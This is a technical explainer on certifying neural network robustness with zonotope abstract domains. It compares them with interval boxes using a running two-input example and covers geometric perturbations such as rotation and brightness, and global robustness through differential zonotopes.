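# Zonotopes and k-ReLU relaxations in neural network certification: what precision they add and what it costs

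## What does a certifier prove, and why must it approximate?

Neural network certification is a branch of formal verification. A certifier takes a trained network and a set of inputs, and tries to prove that some requirement holds for every input in the set. Most often the network classifies images, and the requirement is that small changes to an image don't change its label. Exact proofs can take time exponential in the size of the network, so certifiers usually enclose the values the network can produce in a simpler geometric shape and reason about that shape instead. If the shape is too loose, the proof fails. Zonotopes, which record how quantities vary together, and k-ReLU relaxations, which bound several of the network's nonlinear units jointly, both use more computing time to get a tighter shape.

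### Local robustness

Interest in such proofs comes largely from adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies even though they differ only slightly from one it classifies correctly. Local robustness rules them out. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, describe it as the requirement that all samples in the neighbourhood of a given input receive the same label. Testing cannot establish this property because there are too many inputs to check. In an example from Gehr and colleagues, the 84 brightest pixels in an image of a handwritten 8 can each be brightened independently, which gives more than 10^1154 different images in 64-bit arithmetic.

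Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, writes the definition out formally. A classifier N gives each label j a score N_j(x) and outputs the label with the highest score. It is robust at an image x̄ with label L and radius ε if

argmax_j N_j(x) = L for every x with d(x, x̄) ≤ ε,

where d is some measure of distance. The usual choice is the L∞ distance, the largest change in any single coordinate. The perturbation set (the set of inputs for which the answer must stay the same) is then an L∞ ball: every pixel may move up or down by at most ε, independently of all the others. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, this ball is a box with 784 intervals, one per pixel.

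A certifier can prove that the network assigns label L everywhere on the ball by showing that the margin N_L(x) − N_j(x) stays positive for every other label j. With ten labels, it needs nine lower bounds. This robustness property concerns only one image and one radius, and it can hold even if the network gives the same wrong label throughout the ball.

### Two cases for every unstable neuron

The networks considered here alternate affine layers with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. An affine layer computes z = Wx + b, which gives each neuron a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant. A ReLU then replaces each neuron's value z, called its pre-activation, with max(0, z). The ReLU is active when z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, in which case it outputs 0.

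Certification depends on whether a ReLU can change state within the perturbation set. A ReLU is stable if its pre-activation keeps one sign over the whole set, which makes it linear there. If every ReLU is stable, the whole network is one affine map on the set, and a single formula gives its exact bounds. An unstable ReLU has a pre-activation that can be negative or positive, so there are two cases to consider.

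A small network, which will serve as the example throughout, shows how this goes. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and computes

x3 = x1 + x2, x4 = x1 − x2,
x5 = ReLU(x3), x6 = ReLU(x4),
x7 = x5 + 2·x6.

The property to prove is x7 ≤ 4. If x7 is the wrong label's score and the right label has a constant score of 4, this is a robustness property: it means the wrong label never scores higher than the right one. Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable and there are four cases. The output is linear in the inputs in each case.

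| State of the ReLUs | Output x7 | Range of x7 in this case |
|---|---|---|
| both active | 3·x1 − x2 | [0, 4] |
| only x5 active | x1 + x2 | [0, 2] |
| only x6 active | 2·x1 − 2·x2 | [0, 4] |
| neither active | 0 | 0 |

The true range of x7 is therefore [0, 4]. The network reaches 4 at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, so the property holds with no slack, and any overestimate of the maximum will make the proof fail.

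Four cases are easy to check, but n unstable ReLUs can give 2^n cases, each a separate linear program (optimising a linear function under linear constraints). In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with aircraft collision avoidance networks that have 300 ReLUs each, which would mean about 2 × 10^90 cases at worst. Their solver still proved several properties of these networks because it splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to, and many ReLUs never need splitting.

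Probably no algorithm avoids this growth on every network. Katz and colleagues translated logical formulas into networks to argue that finding an input that violates a property is NP-complete. The formulas consist of clauses with three literals each (a literal is a variable or its negation). A single ReLU can evaluate a clause, because 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)) equals 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. This works when the inputs can only be 0 or 1. The extension to inputs from the whole interval [0, 1] is flawed, because the component meant to keep inputs near 0 or 1 also admits 0.5, and with every input at 0.5 every clause evaluates to 1, whatever the formula. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) notes flaws in the early proofs and repairs them, so the result still holds.

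Certification is the complementary problem of deciding whether no violating input exists. Wurm proved that deciding classification robustness in an L∞ ball is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. The "co" means that short, quickly checkable evidence exists whenever a network is not robust. This evidence lists which ReLUs are active and which label overtakes the original one, and a linear program can check it. Nobody knows of evidence for robustness that is always this short. A fast algorithm for all cases would imply P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

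Verification can also be hard for shallow or narrow networks. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) showed that it stays coNP-hard with only two layers and a single output, like the small network above. The result holds for every input set that contains an open set, so making the ball smaller does not remove the worst case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) finds that the problem is coNP-complete for networks only four neurons wide. It also finds that when such a network runs repeatedly on its own output, even approximating the worst-case output to within a fixed error below 1/4 is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, a fast certifier must return loose bounds on some networks, though one can hope that its bounds are tight on the networks people care about.

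### Enclosing the values instead of listing the cases

Abstract interpretation is a general theory for reasoning about everything a program might do without running it on every input, and it predates its use on neural networks. Its main parts are abstract domains and abstract transformers. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes, that represent sets of values. An abstract transformer is a rule that takes a shape through one operation of the program and produces a shape containing every reachable value.

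Gehr and colleagues state the condition precisely. Let f be one operation, let a be a shape, let γ(a) be the set of points inside it, and let f# be the abstract transformer for f. The transformer is sound if

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)),

that is, if the new shape contains the image of every point of the old one. Sound transformers compose. If every layer has one, the certifier can start from a shape around the perturbation set, apply them in order, and end with a shape that contains every output the network can produce. If all the points in that final shape satisfy the property, so do all the real outputs.

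The simplest domain is the box, which gives each variable its own interval. For a weighted sum, the upper bound takes the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative one, and the lower bound does the reverse. For a ReLU, the interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole analysis costs about as much as running the network twice. On the small network it goes as follows:

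x3 and x4 lie in [−2, 2],
x5 and x6 lie in [0, 2],
x7 lies in [0 + 2·0, 2 + 2·2] = [0, 6].

Box analysis proves x7 ≤ 6 but fails to prove x7 ≤ 4. Every interval before the last is exact, and x5 and x6 each take every value from 0 to 2. The overestimate comes from adding these two intervals. For x7 to reach 6, x5 and x6 must both equal 2. That requires x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2, so x1 = 2, but x1 never exceeds 1. The box cannot record that x3 and x4 depend on the same two inputs.

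This loss of precision does not depend on the ReLUs. If the inputs are narrowed to x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.25, 0.25], both ReLUs are stable and active, so the network computes 3·x1 − x2, and its exact range is [1.25, 3.25]. Box analysis, going layer by layer, still returns [0.75, 3.75]. Gehr and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with four input points and the linear expression 2·x1 − x2. Its lowest value on the four points is −1, but the box gives a lower bound of −3, which is too low to prove that the expression stays above −2.

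Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, handled the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues report that earlier dedicated tools had managed only very small networks, for instance one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. A year after Reluplex, Gehr and colleagues brought abstract interpretation to deep networks with their analyser AI2. It proved robustness properties of convolutional networks (the usual design for images) with 53,000 neurons, and on fully connected networks of 1,200 neurons or more it took a few minutes where Reluplex took hours. The comparison somewhat favours AI2, since Reluplex is designed to reach a definite answer and AI2 may return none, but it still shows that approximation can make certification faster and extend it to larger networks.

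### What a failed proof means

A certifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can certify every true one. For numerical bounds, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) defines completeness as returning the exact bound in all cases. Splitting every unstable ReLU is sound and complete, but it may never finish in practice. Box analysis and the triangle relaxation, which is the tightest convex enclosure of each ReLU considered separately, are sound but incomplete.

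A success therefore proves the property, while a failure leaves open whether it is true. For example, box analysis gives x7 an upper bound of 6, so it cannot prove either x7 ≤ 4, which is true, or x7 ≤ 3, which is false because the input x1 = 1, x2 = −1 violates it. We cannot tell from the bound alone whether the property is false or the shape was too loose. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, call a failure on a true property a "false positive", meaning a false alarm rather than a false certificate.

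When ERAN, the analyser from ETH Zurich that incorporates AI2, fails to prove a network safe, it searches for an adversarial example. It reports "Verified safe" after a proof and "Verified unsafe" if the search succeeds. If both the proof and the search fail, it reports "Failed", which leaves open whether the network is safe.

The soundness proofs above assume exact real numbers, but computers round. If rounding moves a bound slightly inward, the bound may exclude a reachable value, and the certificate is then invalid in principle. Singh and colleagues avoid this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up at each step. ERAN does the same except when it calls an outside solver for linear programs, as some of its more precise analyses do. Those analyses are sound only up to the solver's numerical error.

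### Certified accuracy

Researchers compare certifiers by certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the certifier proves robust at a chosen ε. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which an attack finds no adversarial example. It is an upper bound on certified accuracy, because a sound certifier never proves an input robust if an adversarial example exists. The share of inputs that are in fact robust lies between the two.

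Certified accuracy can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. For a fully connected MNIST network with no special training, ETH Zurich reports results on the first 1,000 test images at ε = 0.026, using an analysis that bounds ReLUs in groups. The network classifies 960 images correctly (96.0% ordinary accuracy), at most 842 of these can be robust, and ERAN certifies 510 (51.0% certified accuracy), leaving 332 undecided. For a large convolutional network trained with a defence called DiffAI, at the much larger ε = 0.3, 929 images are classified correctly, at most 804 can be robust, and 775 are certified, leaving only 29 undecided. Certified accuracy therefore depends at least as much on the network as on the certifier, and two certifiers can be compared only on the same network, images and radius. The denominator must also match, because ERAN also prints the proportion of correctly classified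 images that it certifies, which for the first network would be 53% rather than 51%.

Some of those 332 undecided images may have adversarial examples that no attack has found, and no sound certifier can prove those images robust. The rest are robust, and a certifier that uses a tighter shape could prove it.

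## What does a zonotope keep that a box loses?

Box analysis fails on the small network because it treats x3 and x4 as unrelated. A zonotope keeps the relation between them by writing every value as a formula in a shared set of unknowns. Two values that depend on the same input then contain the same unknown, which can cancel when the values are added or subtracted.

### Two ways to write the same set

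The first definition starts from single variables. An affine form for a variable x is an expression

x = a0 + a1·e1 + a2·e2 + … + ap·ep,

where a0, …, ap are fixed numbers and e1, …, ep are noise symbols, each free to take any value between −1 and 1 whatever the others do. (Most papers write the symbols as ε1, ε2 and so on, but ε is the radius here.) A zonotope is the set of all points that a list of affine forms produces as their common noise symbols vary. Singh and colleagues, whose certifier DeepZ uses this definition, trace the advantage over intervals to the sharing: a symbol that occurs in two forms ties the two variables together.

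In the small network, x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], so x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Then x3 = e1 + e2 and x4 = e1 − e2. An input that ranges over [l, u] becomes (l + u)/2 + e·(u − l)/2, with a separate symbol e for each input.

The second definition collects the constants a0 of all the variables in a vector c, the centre, and the other coefficients in a matrix G with one row per variable and one column per symbol. The zonotope is then

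Z = { c + G·e : every entry of e lies in [−1, 1] }.

The columns of G are the generators. For the pair (x3, x4), the centre is (0, 0) and the generators are (1, 1) and (1, −1).

The definitions agree because the i-th entry of c + G·e is c_i + G_i1·e1 + … + G_ip·ep, which is the affine form of the i-th variable. Each row of G therefore shows how one variable depends on all the symbols, and each column shows how one symbol affects all the variables.

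The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) also uses the generators to draw the zonotope for the pair (2 + e1, 3 + e1 + e2). The first generator, (1, 1), stretches the centre (2, 3) into a line segment from (1, 2) to (3, 4). The second, (0, 1), stretches every point of that segment one unit up and one unit down, which makes a parallelogram. In the plane, each further generator that points in a new direction adds a pair of parallel sides. With only one variable, a zonotope is always an interval, so zonotopes differ from boxes only in how they describe several variables jointly.

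### Reading off ranges

The range of an affine form is

a0 ± (|a1| + |a2| + … + |ap|).

The symbols vary independently, so we get the maximum by setting each symbol to 1 if its coefficient is positive and to −1 if its coefficient is negative. The opposite choice gives the minimum. For x3, the bounds are 0 ± (1 + 1), or [−2, 2].

The same formula covers any linear function of the variables. As Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, write it, the minimum of w·x + b over a zonotope with generators g1, …, gp is exactly

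w·c + b − (|w·g1| + … + |w·gp|).

This is useful for robustness margins, because the difference between two scores can have a much tighter range than the scores' separate ranges imply. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives an example with outputs y0 = 3·e0 + 2·e1 − 2 and y1 = e0 + 2·e1, where the property to prove is y0 ≤ y1. Separately, y0 lies in [−7, 3] and y1 in [−3, 3]. These intervals overlap, so they don't prove the property. But y0 − y1 = 2·e0 − 2, which lies in [−4, 0], so the property holds. The PyRAT verifier adds an affine layer to the end of the network to compute such differences while the symbols are still available.

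### Affine layers are exact

Suppose that the values entering an affine layer fill the zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G. The layer computes Wx + b, and substituting x = c + G·e gives

W(c + G·e) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)·e.

The right-hand side is again a zonotope, with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG. It contains exactly the images of the old points, so the layer adds no error. The vector e is the same on both sides, so each output point stays paired with the input point that produced it. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) states the stronger result that the layer remains exact if we fix some of the symbols and let only the others vary.

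A box has no such guarantee. In the small network, x3 + x4 equals 2·x1, so it lies in [−2, 2]. The zonotope gives this interval exactly, because (e1 + e2) + (e1 − e2) = 2·e1. The box adds [−2, 2] to [−2, 2] and gets [−4, 4], which is twice as wide. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls this weakness of intervals by its usual name, the dependency problem.

There is a simple formula for the damage. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, define the wrapping cost of a generator g at a linear map M as

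‖ |M|·|g| ‖₁ − ‖ M·g ‖₁,

where |M| and |g| have the absolute values of the entries of M and g, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The first term measures how far g would reach after the map if a box had replaced it beforehand, and the second how far it really reaches. For x3 + x4 the map is the row (1, 1). The generator (1, 1) costs 2 − 2 = 0, and the generator (1, −1) costs 2 − 0 = 2. That 2 is exactly the gap between the box's bound of 4 and the true bound of 2. The cost vanishes only when nothing cancels, and in a trained network, where weights of both signs are common, something usually does.

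Exactness on affine layers also settles the stable example from the previous section, where x1 lies in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.25, 0.25]. The affine forms are

x1 = 0.75 + 0.25·e1, x2 = 0.25·e2,
x3 = 0.75 + 0.25·e1 + 0.25·e2,
x4 = 0.75 + 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2.

Both pre-activations lie in [0.25, 1.25], so both ReLUs are active and leave the forms unchanged. The output is x7 = x3 + 2·x4 = 2.25 + 0.75·e1 − 0.25·e2, with range [1.25, 3.25]. This range is exact, whereas the box gave [0.75, 3.75].

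### A diamond inside a square

On the original inputs, the zonotope of (x3, x4) is the diamond |x3| + |x4| ≤ 2. Its corners, where each symbol is 1 or −1, are (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The box around it is the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], which has twice the area. The false maximum of x7 = 6 in box analysis requires the point (2, 2), which is in the square but outside the diamond.

The small network is a simplified version of one in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019). That paper describes the same diamond with four inequalities, which keep x3 + x4 and x3 − x4 each between −2 and 2. In noise symbols, x3 + x4 is 2·e1 and x3 − x4 is 2·e2, so the inequalities only require the two inputs to stay in their intervals.

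### Nothing gained at the input

It's easy to assume that a zonotope describes the perturbation set better than a box does. For an L∞ ball this is false, because the ball already is a box. Written as a zonotope, it has the original image as its centre and one generator per pixel, of length ε and parallel to that pixel's axis. Clipping the pixels to their allowed range changes some of the intervals but still leaves a box. (Sets in which pixels vary together are another matter, and come in the next section.)

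After the first affine layer, the zonotope still gives each neuron the same range as the box. Each pixel occurs only once in a neuron's weighted sum, so no terms can cancel and the box bounds on the first pre-activations are already exact. Both analyses give x3 and x4 the range [−2, 2], and in any network both have the same unstable ReLUs in the first layer. The zonotope also captures the neurons' joint shape, the diamond instead of the square, but this improves a bound only once a later layer combines the neurons.

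*A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) uses hybrid zonotopes, in which a variable can have its own uncorrelated error, as in a box, besides its shared symbols. A "correlation layer" picks some variables and turns each one's own error into a new symbol that later layers can share. This doesn't change the set of points, but it makes the analysis of later layers more precise. Each new symbol adds computation time, so one version picks only the k variables with the largest upper bounds.

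### The price of the generators

A box stores two numbers per neuron, while a zonotope with p noise symbols stores p + 1, one for the centre and one for each symbol. An L∞ ball perturbs every pixel, so p is 784 for MNIST. CIFAR-10 photographs have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so p is 3,072.

| Storage for one layer of 1,000 neurons | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| box | 2,000 numbers | 2,000 numbers |
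| zonotope, input symbols only | 785,000 numbers | 3,073,000 numbers |

The arithmetic grows in the same proportion. To compute Wc + b and WG for MNIST, the certifier multiplies W by 785 vectors, as much work as sending 785 images through the layer. A box takes about as much work as two images, so the zonotope takes roughly 390 times as much work as a box for MNIST and roughly 1,500 times as much for CIFAR-10. These figures are for fully connected layers. In a convolutional network, each early neuron depends on only a small patch of the image, so most of its coefficients are zero.

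Matrix products of this kind run well on graphics processors, which PyRAT can use. But PyRAT cannot change the rounding mode on these processors, so it loses its protection against rounding errors.

The number of symbols also grows through the network, since unstable ReLUs add new ones. To limit this growth, a certifier can replace some generators with fewer, larger ones. Girard's method puts a box around the surplus generators. It sums their absolute values in each coordinate and uses the sums as the lengths of new generators parallel to the axes. Applied to both generators of the diamond, this gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), which produce the square again. The result is still sound, but the coordinates no longer share symbols.

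*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) measures how much precision the extra generators preserve. The networks model physical systems, and each output becomes the next input. After every step, Girard's method reduces the zonotope to a fixed order, which is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions. For eight-layer networks modelling a tank system and a pendulum, raising the order from 20 to 200 made the enclosure after 20 steps about ten times smaller, with little change between 100 and 200. The factor of ten can't be assumed to hold for image classifiers, because errors here build up over repeated runs and a classifier runs only once.

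How the certifier removes generators also matters. Krsmanović and colleagues use their wrapping cost to decide whether to box each surplus generator or absorb it by lengthening generators that stay. On eleven benchmark scenarios with nonlinear dynamical systems, this gave tighter results than the best single method in almost all cases and took about 10% longer on average. They expect it to suit neural network verification too, but they didn't test it there.

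### Why symmetry is a limit

If e is an allowed choice of noise symbols, then so is −e. A zonotope that contains c + G·e therefore also contains c − G·e, its mirror image through the centre c. A set without this symmetry cannot be a zonotope, which rules out triangles and many other sets that would be useful to describe in certification.

At the small network's first ReLU layer, replacing the negative coordinates of the diamond by 0 gives the exact set of values that (x5, x6) can take, a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Because zonotopes are centrally symmetric, any zonotope around this triangle contains extra points. The square [0, 2] × [0, 2] adds the corner (2, 2), where x7 = 6, so the proof of x7 ≤ 4 fails. The parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 2) is also a zonotope around the triangle and has the same area as the square, but x7 never exceeds 4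 on it. Central symmetry therefore doesn't rule out a proof. The certifier would have to find the right zonotope, however, and the usual ReLU rule handles each neuron separately, without searching for one.

Splitting into cases has the same limit. If a certifier considers only the inputs for which x5 is active, it keeps the half of the diamond with x3 ≥ 0, which is again a triangle. Lemesle and colleagues handle such cuts with constrained zonotopes, which keep the affine forms and add linear inequalities between the noise symbols. Here, adding e1 + e2 ≥ 0 describes the triangle exactly.

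The drawback is that the range formula no longer gives tight bounds, and finding the exact range becomes an optimisation problem. PyRAT gets around this with multipliers. For one constraint A1·e1 + … + Ap·ep + d ≥ 0 and any number λ ≥ 0,

a0 − λ·d − (|a1 − λ·A1| + … + |ap − λ·Ap|)

is a valid lower bound on the affine form, and a gradient search looks for the λ that makes it largest. For x3 on the half-diamond, λ = 0 gives the old bound of −2, and λ = 1 gives the exact minimum, 0.

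## Which perturbation sets are better described by a zonotope?

An L∞ ball is already a box, so a zonotope can't describe it more tightly. But the ball is a poor model of many real changes to an image. When the brightness or camera angle changes, that single number determines how all the pixels change together. A box around the resulting images lets each pixel change independently, so it also includes many images that no change in brightness or angle would produce.

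### One symbol for 784 pixels

Suppose that a change in brightness adds the same amount t to every pixel of an MNIST image p, with t anywhere between −δ and δ. The possible images form a line segment. As affine forms, they are

x_i = p_i + δ·e1 for i = 1, …, 784,

with the same e1 in every pixel. This is a zonotope with a single generator, (δ, …, δ), and it contains no other images. The smallest box around the segment is the whole L∞ ball of radius δ.

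Now take a score that is linear in the pixels, with weights w_1, …, w_784. By the range formula, the score can move away from its original value by at most

δ·|w_1 + … + w_784| on the zonotope,
δ·(|w_1| + … + |w_784|) on the box.

If half the weights are 0.01, the other half are −0.01 and δ = 0.1, the box allows a change of 0.784 and the zonotope allows none. Trained weights won't cancel exactly. If their signs were random, their sum would typically be about √784 × 0.01 = 0.28, and the zonotope would allow a change of about 0.028, which is 1/28 of what the box allows.

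A zonotope usually gives narrower ranges than a box for a brightness change, starting at the first pre-activation, so some ReLUs that are unstable under the box become stable. For an L∞ ball, the two shapes give the same ranges in the first layer. A brightness change needs only one symbol at first, so the zonotope stores 2,000 numbers for a layer of 1,000 neurons, as many as a box, until unstable ReLUs add symbols.

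*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader et al., 2019) models contrast and brightness changes together by replacing each pixel value p_i with α·p_i + β. If α ranges over [1 − a, 1 + a] and β over [−b, b], then x_i = p_i + a·p_i·e1 + b·e2, so the perturbed images form exactly a zonotope with two generators.

Both formulas ignore the legal range of the pixels. A pixel at 0.95 can't rise to 1.05 if white is 1, and a black pixel can't get any darker. Clipping bends the line segment into a path with corners, and parts of that path lie outside the segment. (When the image darkens, the black background stays at 0 while the strokes fade.) A proof for the straight segment therefore doesn't cover the clipped images. One repair is to make the clipping part of the network, because

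clip(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1),

but this adds ReLUs, with their own loss of precision. Another is to cut the range of t wherever some pixel reaches 0 or 1. Between two cuts, every pixel either stays fixed or moves with t, so each piece is again an exact zonotope with one generator. With 256 grey levels and δ = 0.1, there are at most 52 pieces.

### Rotation and other geometric changes

A rotation also has only one parameter, but the pixel values aren't linear in it. To find the value of a pixel in the rotated image, we rotate its coordinates back by the angle and interpolate between the four nearest original pixels. As the angle varies, the pixel's value follows a curve, with a kink wherever the rotated-back coordinates cross into a new cell of the pixel grid.

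DeepG, a system by Balunović and colleagues, encloses this curve between two straight lines. More generally, it bounds each pixel from below and above by linear functions of the transformation parameters and looks for the bounds with the smallest average gap to the true value.

Their worked example is one pixel of a handwritten digit, for rotation angles φ from 0 to π/4. At the sampled angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program finds the best line below all five points, 1.07 − 0.90·φ, which touches the points at 0.1 and 0.7. This line may lie above the curve between samples, so DeepG bounds the largest violation, meaning the most by which the line exceeds the curve anywhere on the interval. It splits the interval into pieces, evaluates the violation at each midpoint, and adds a bound on the violation's slope times half the piece's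 width, which covers any change within the piece. It keeps splitting the piece with the highest total until the bound on the violation is within a chosen tolerance. Here the violation comes to 0.08 and the tolerance is 0.02, so lowering the line by 0.10 gives a sound bound, 0.97 − 0.90·φ. Balunović and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the bounds approach the best possible ones as the number of samples grows, up to the tolerance.

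The two lines need not be parallel, so the region between them isn't quite a zonotope. It becomes one if we take the line midway between them and widen it on both sides by half the largest gap:

x_i = a_i + b_i·e1 + r_i·f_i.

Here e1 represents the angle and is shared by all pixels, while the noise symbol f_i applies only to pixel i and accounts for the curvature. Where the curve is smooth, halving the range of angles cuts r_i to about a quarter of its size but only halves the box's interval.

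DeepG passes its two lines per pixel to DeepPoly, a certifier that gives every neuron a linear lower and upper bound. Its results therefore measure the gain from tying pixels to shared parameters, and only indirectly the gain from a zonotope analysis. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that Balunović and colleagues certified, using 100 random test images per dataset. (Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey images of clothing.) Both methods used DeepPoly and the same splits of the parameter range, and their running times were roughly equal.

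| Transformation | Interval bounds | Linear bounds (DeepG) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation by up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift by up to 2 pixels in each direction | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, scaling and contrast ±5%, rotation ±5°, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling by up to 20% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation by up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° with shearing ±2% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

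Even with linear bounds, DeepG certified only about a third of the images in the third row, although an attack that tried 100 random transformations per image never fooled the network.

Balunović and colleagues also built an alternative that keeps linear bounds at every step of the transformation, with a separate rule for each addition and multiplication. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, it certified 14% of the images, compared with none for intervals and 90% for DeepG. Much of DeepG's gain therefore comes from bounding the whole transformation at once, before small errors can accumulate.

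How much DeepG's bounds improve on interval bounds also depends on how the network was trained. On a residual network of 312,000 neurons trained on adversarial examples, DeepG's bounds certified 91.1% of images for rotations of up to 2°, while interval bounds certified 1.3%. On a network of 558,000 neurons trained with DiffAI, DeepG's bounds certified 82.2% and interval bounds 77.8%, but this network's ordinary accuracy is only 40.2%, compared with 83.8% for the first.

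### The average of two rotated images

Enclosing a large range of rotations in a single convex region can make certification impossible, even if the network classifies every rotated image correctly. Zonotopes, boxes and regions between linear bounds are all convex, so if they contain two images, they also contain the average of the two. For example, rotating a minus sign by 45° in each direction gives two diagonal strokes, whose average is a faint ×. If the network correctly reads this as a multiplication sign, no convex region containing the full range of rotations can be used to prove that the network always reads a minus. Tighter bounds don't help, because even the smallest convex set around the rotated images (their convex hull) contains the ×.

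The way out is to split the range of angles and certify each slice separately, which all of these methods do. How finely they can split depends on speed. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced DeepG's linear programs with a direct formula. The best line always passes through at least one sampled point, so their version, Super-DeepG, tries each point in turn, for all pixels in parallel on a graphics processor. For MNIST rotations of up to 30° in slices of 1°, both versions certified 98 of 100 images, which is every image the network classified correctly. DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG 0.4. (DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, so part of this speed-up comes from the hardware.)

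With slices of 6°, Super-DeepG certified only 86 images. PWL, which encloses the images in a more complicated polytope, certified 91 with the same slices but took 28.3 seconds per image by its published figures. In this comparison, using finer slices certified more images than using a tighter shape, and took far less time.

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) takes splitting much further. Its interval bounds don't depend on the parameters, so they are fast enough to compute for a very large number of slices. Cohen and colleagues tested the method, FGV, on the CIFAR-10 network from the DeepG experiments, for rotations of up to 10°. FGV levelled off at 23% of images certified, with slices of 0.00002° (a million per image) and 44 seconds of computation, while Super-DeepG certified 65% with slices of 1° in 1.9 seconds. On an MNIST network trained specially for FGV, however,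 both methods certified about 94%, and FGV took 0.002 seconds per image against 0.17 for Super-DeepG. This suggests that a box may well be enough if one can choose how the network is trained.

*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG's enclosures for attack research, to prove that its adversarial examples withstand a whole range of geometric transformations.

### When every pixel moves by itself

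Images can also deform unevenly, like print on crumpled paper. ETH Zurich's analyser ERAN describes these vector field deformations by limiting how far each pixel may move and how much the movements of neighbouring pixels may differ. In ERAN's own example, these limits are 0.3 and 0.1.

The second limit, on smoothness, makes the pixels' movements depend on one another. Without it, each pixel moves independently and its value ranges over its own interval, so the set of deformed images is exactly a box, and a zonotope can't describe it more precisely.

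For two neighbours that move along one line by amounts v1 and v2, the conditions |v1| ≤ 0.3, |v2| ≤ 0.3 and |v1 − v2| ≤ 0.1 describe a hexagon, and this hexagon is a zonotope:

v1 = 0.25·e1 + 0.05·e2, v2 = 0.25·e1 + 0.05·e3.

With three pixels in a row, the set of allowed values is no longer a zonotope. Every face of a zonotope must be centrally symmetric, but if we fix v1 at 0.3, the allowed values of (v2, v3) form a trapezoid with parallel sides of length 0.2 and 0.1, which has no such symmetry. The pixel values also depend on the movements through interpolation, as they do for rotations. ERAN certifies these deformations with DeepPoly or RefinePoly rather than with zonotopes. RefinePoly adds solvers and joint bounds on groups of ReLUs.

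### Pairs of inputs

The hexagon is also useful for global robustness. Local robustness concerns only the inputs near one image, but we would like to know that a network is robust everywhere. Global robustness requires that any two inputs x and y that differ by at most ε in each coordinate get the same label. No network that uses more than one label can satisfy this, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Athavale and colleagues therefore require agreement only if the network's confidence at x, the probability it assigns to its chosen label, is above some threshold τ.

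To certify this with zonotopes, one has to describe both inputs at once. For a coordinate between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, Athavale and colleagues go through several encodings that fail:

- If x and y use the same symbol, their difference is always 0 and the proof covers no real perturbation.
- If they use separate symbols, the difference ranges over [−1, 1], ten times too far.
- If y is x plus a symbol of its own, y ranges over [−0.1, 1.1] and leaves the input region.

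Their solution gives the inputs one large symbol in common and a small one each:

x = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e2, y = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e3.

This is again a hexagon, and a machine-checked proof confirms that it contains exactly the pairs we want. The construction is called a differential halo zonotope. It is "differential" because an additional affine form tracks the difference x − y through the network. Without this form, the two runs would pick up unrelated errors at every unstable ReLU. In one example, two copies of a small network receive the same input, so their values can't differ. At an unstable neuron, subtracting the two separate enclosures still gives [−1, 1] for the difference, while the additional form gives exactly 0.

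If we split the input range in two and certify each half separately, we miss pairs with one input in each half. Athavale and colleagues split the noise symbols instead, which produces slightly overlapping halves and misses no pairs.

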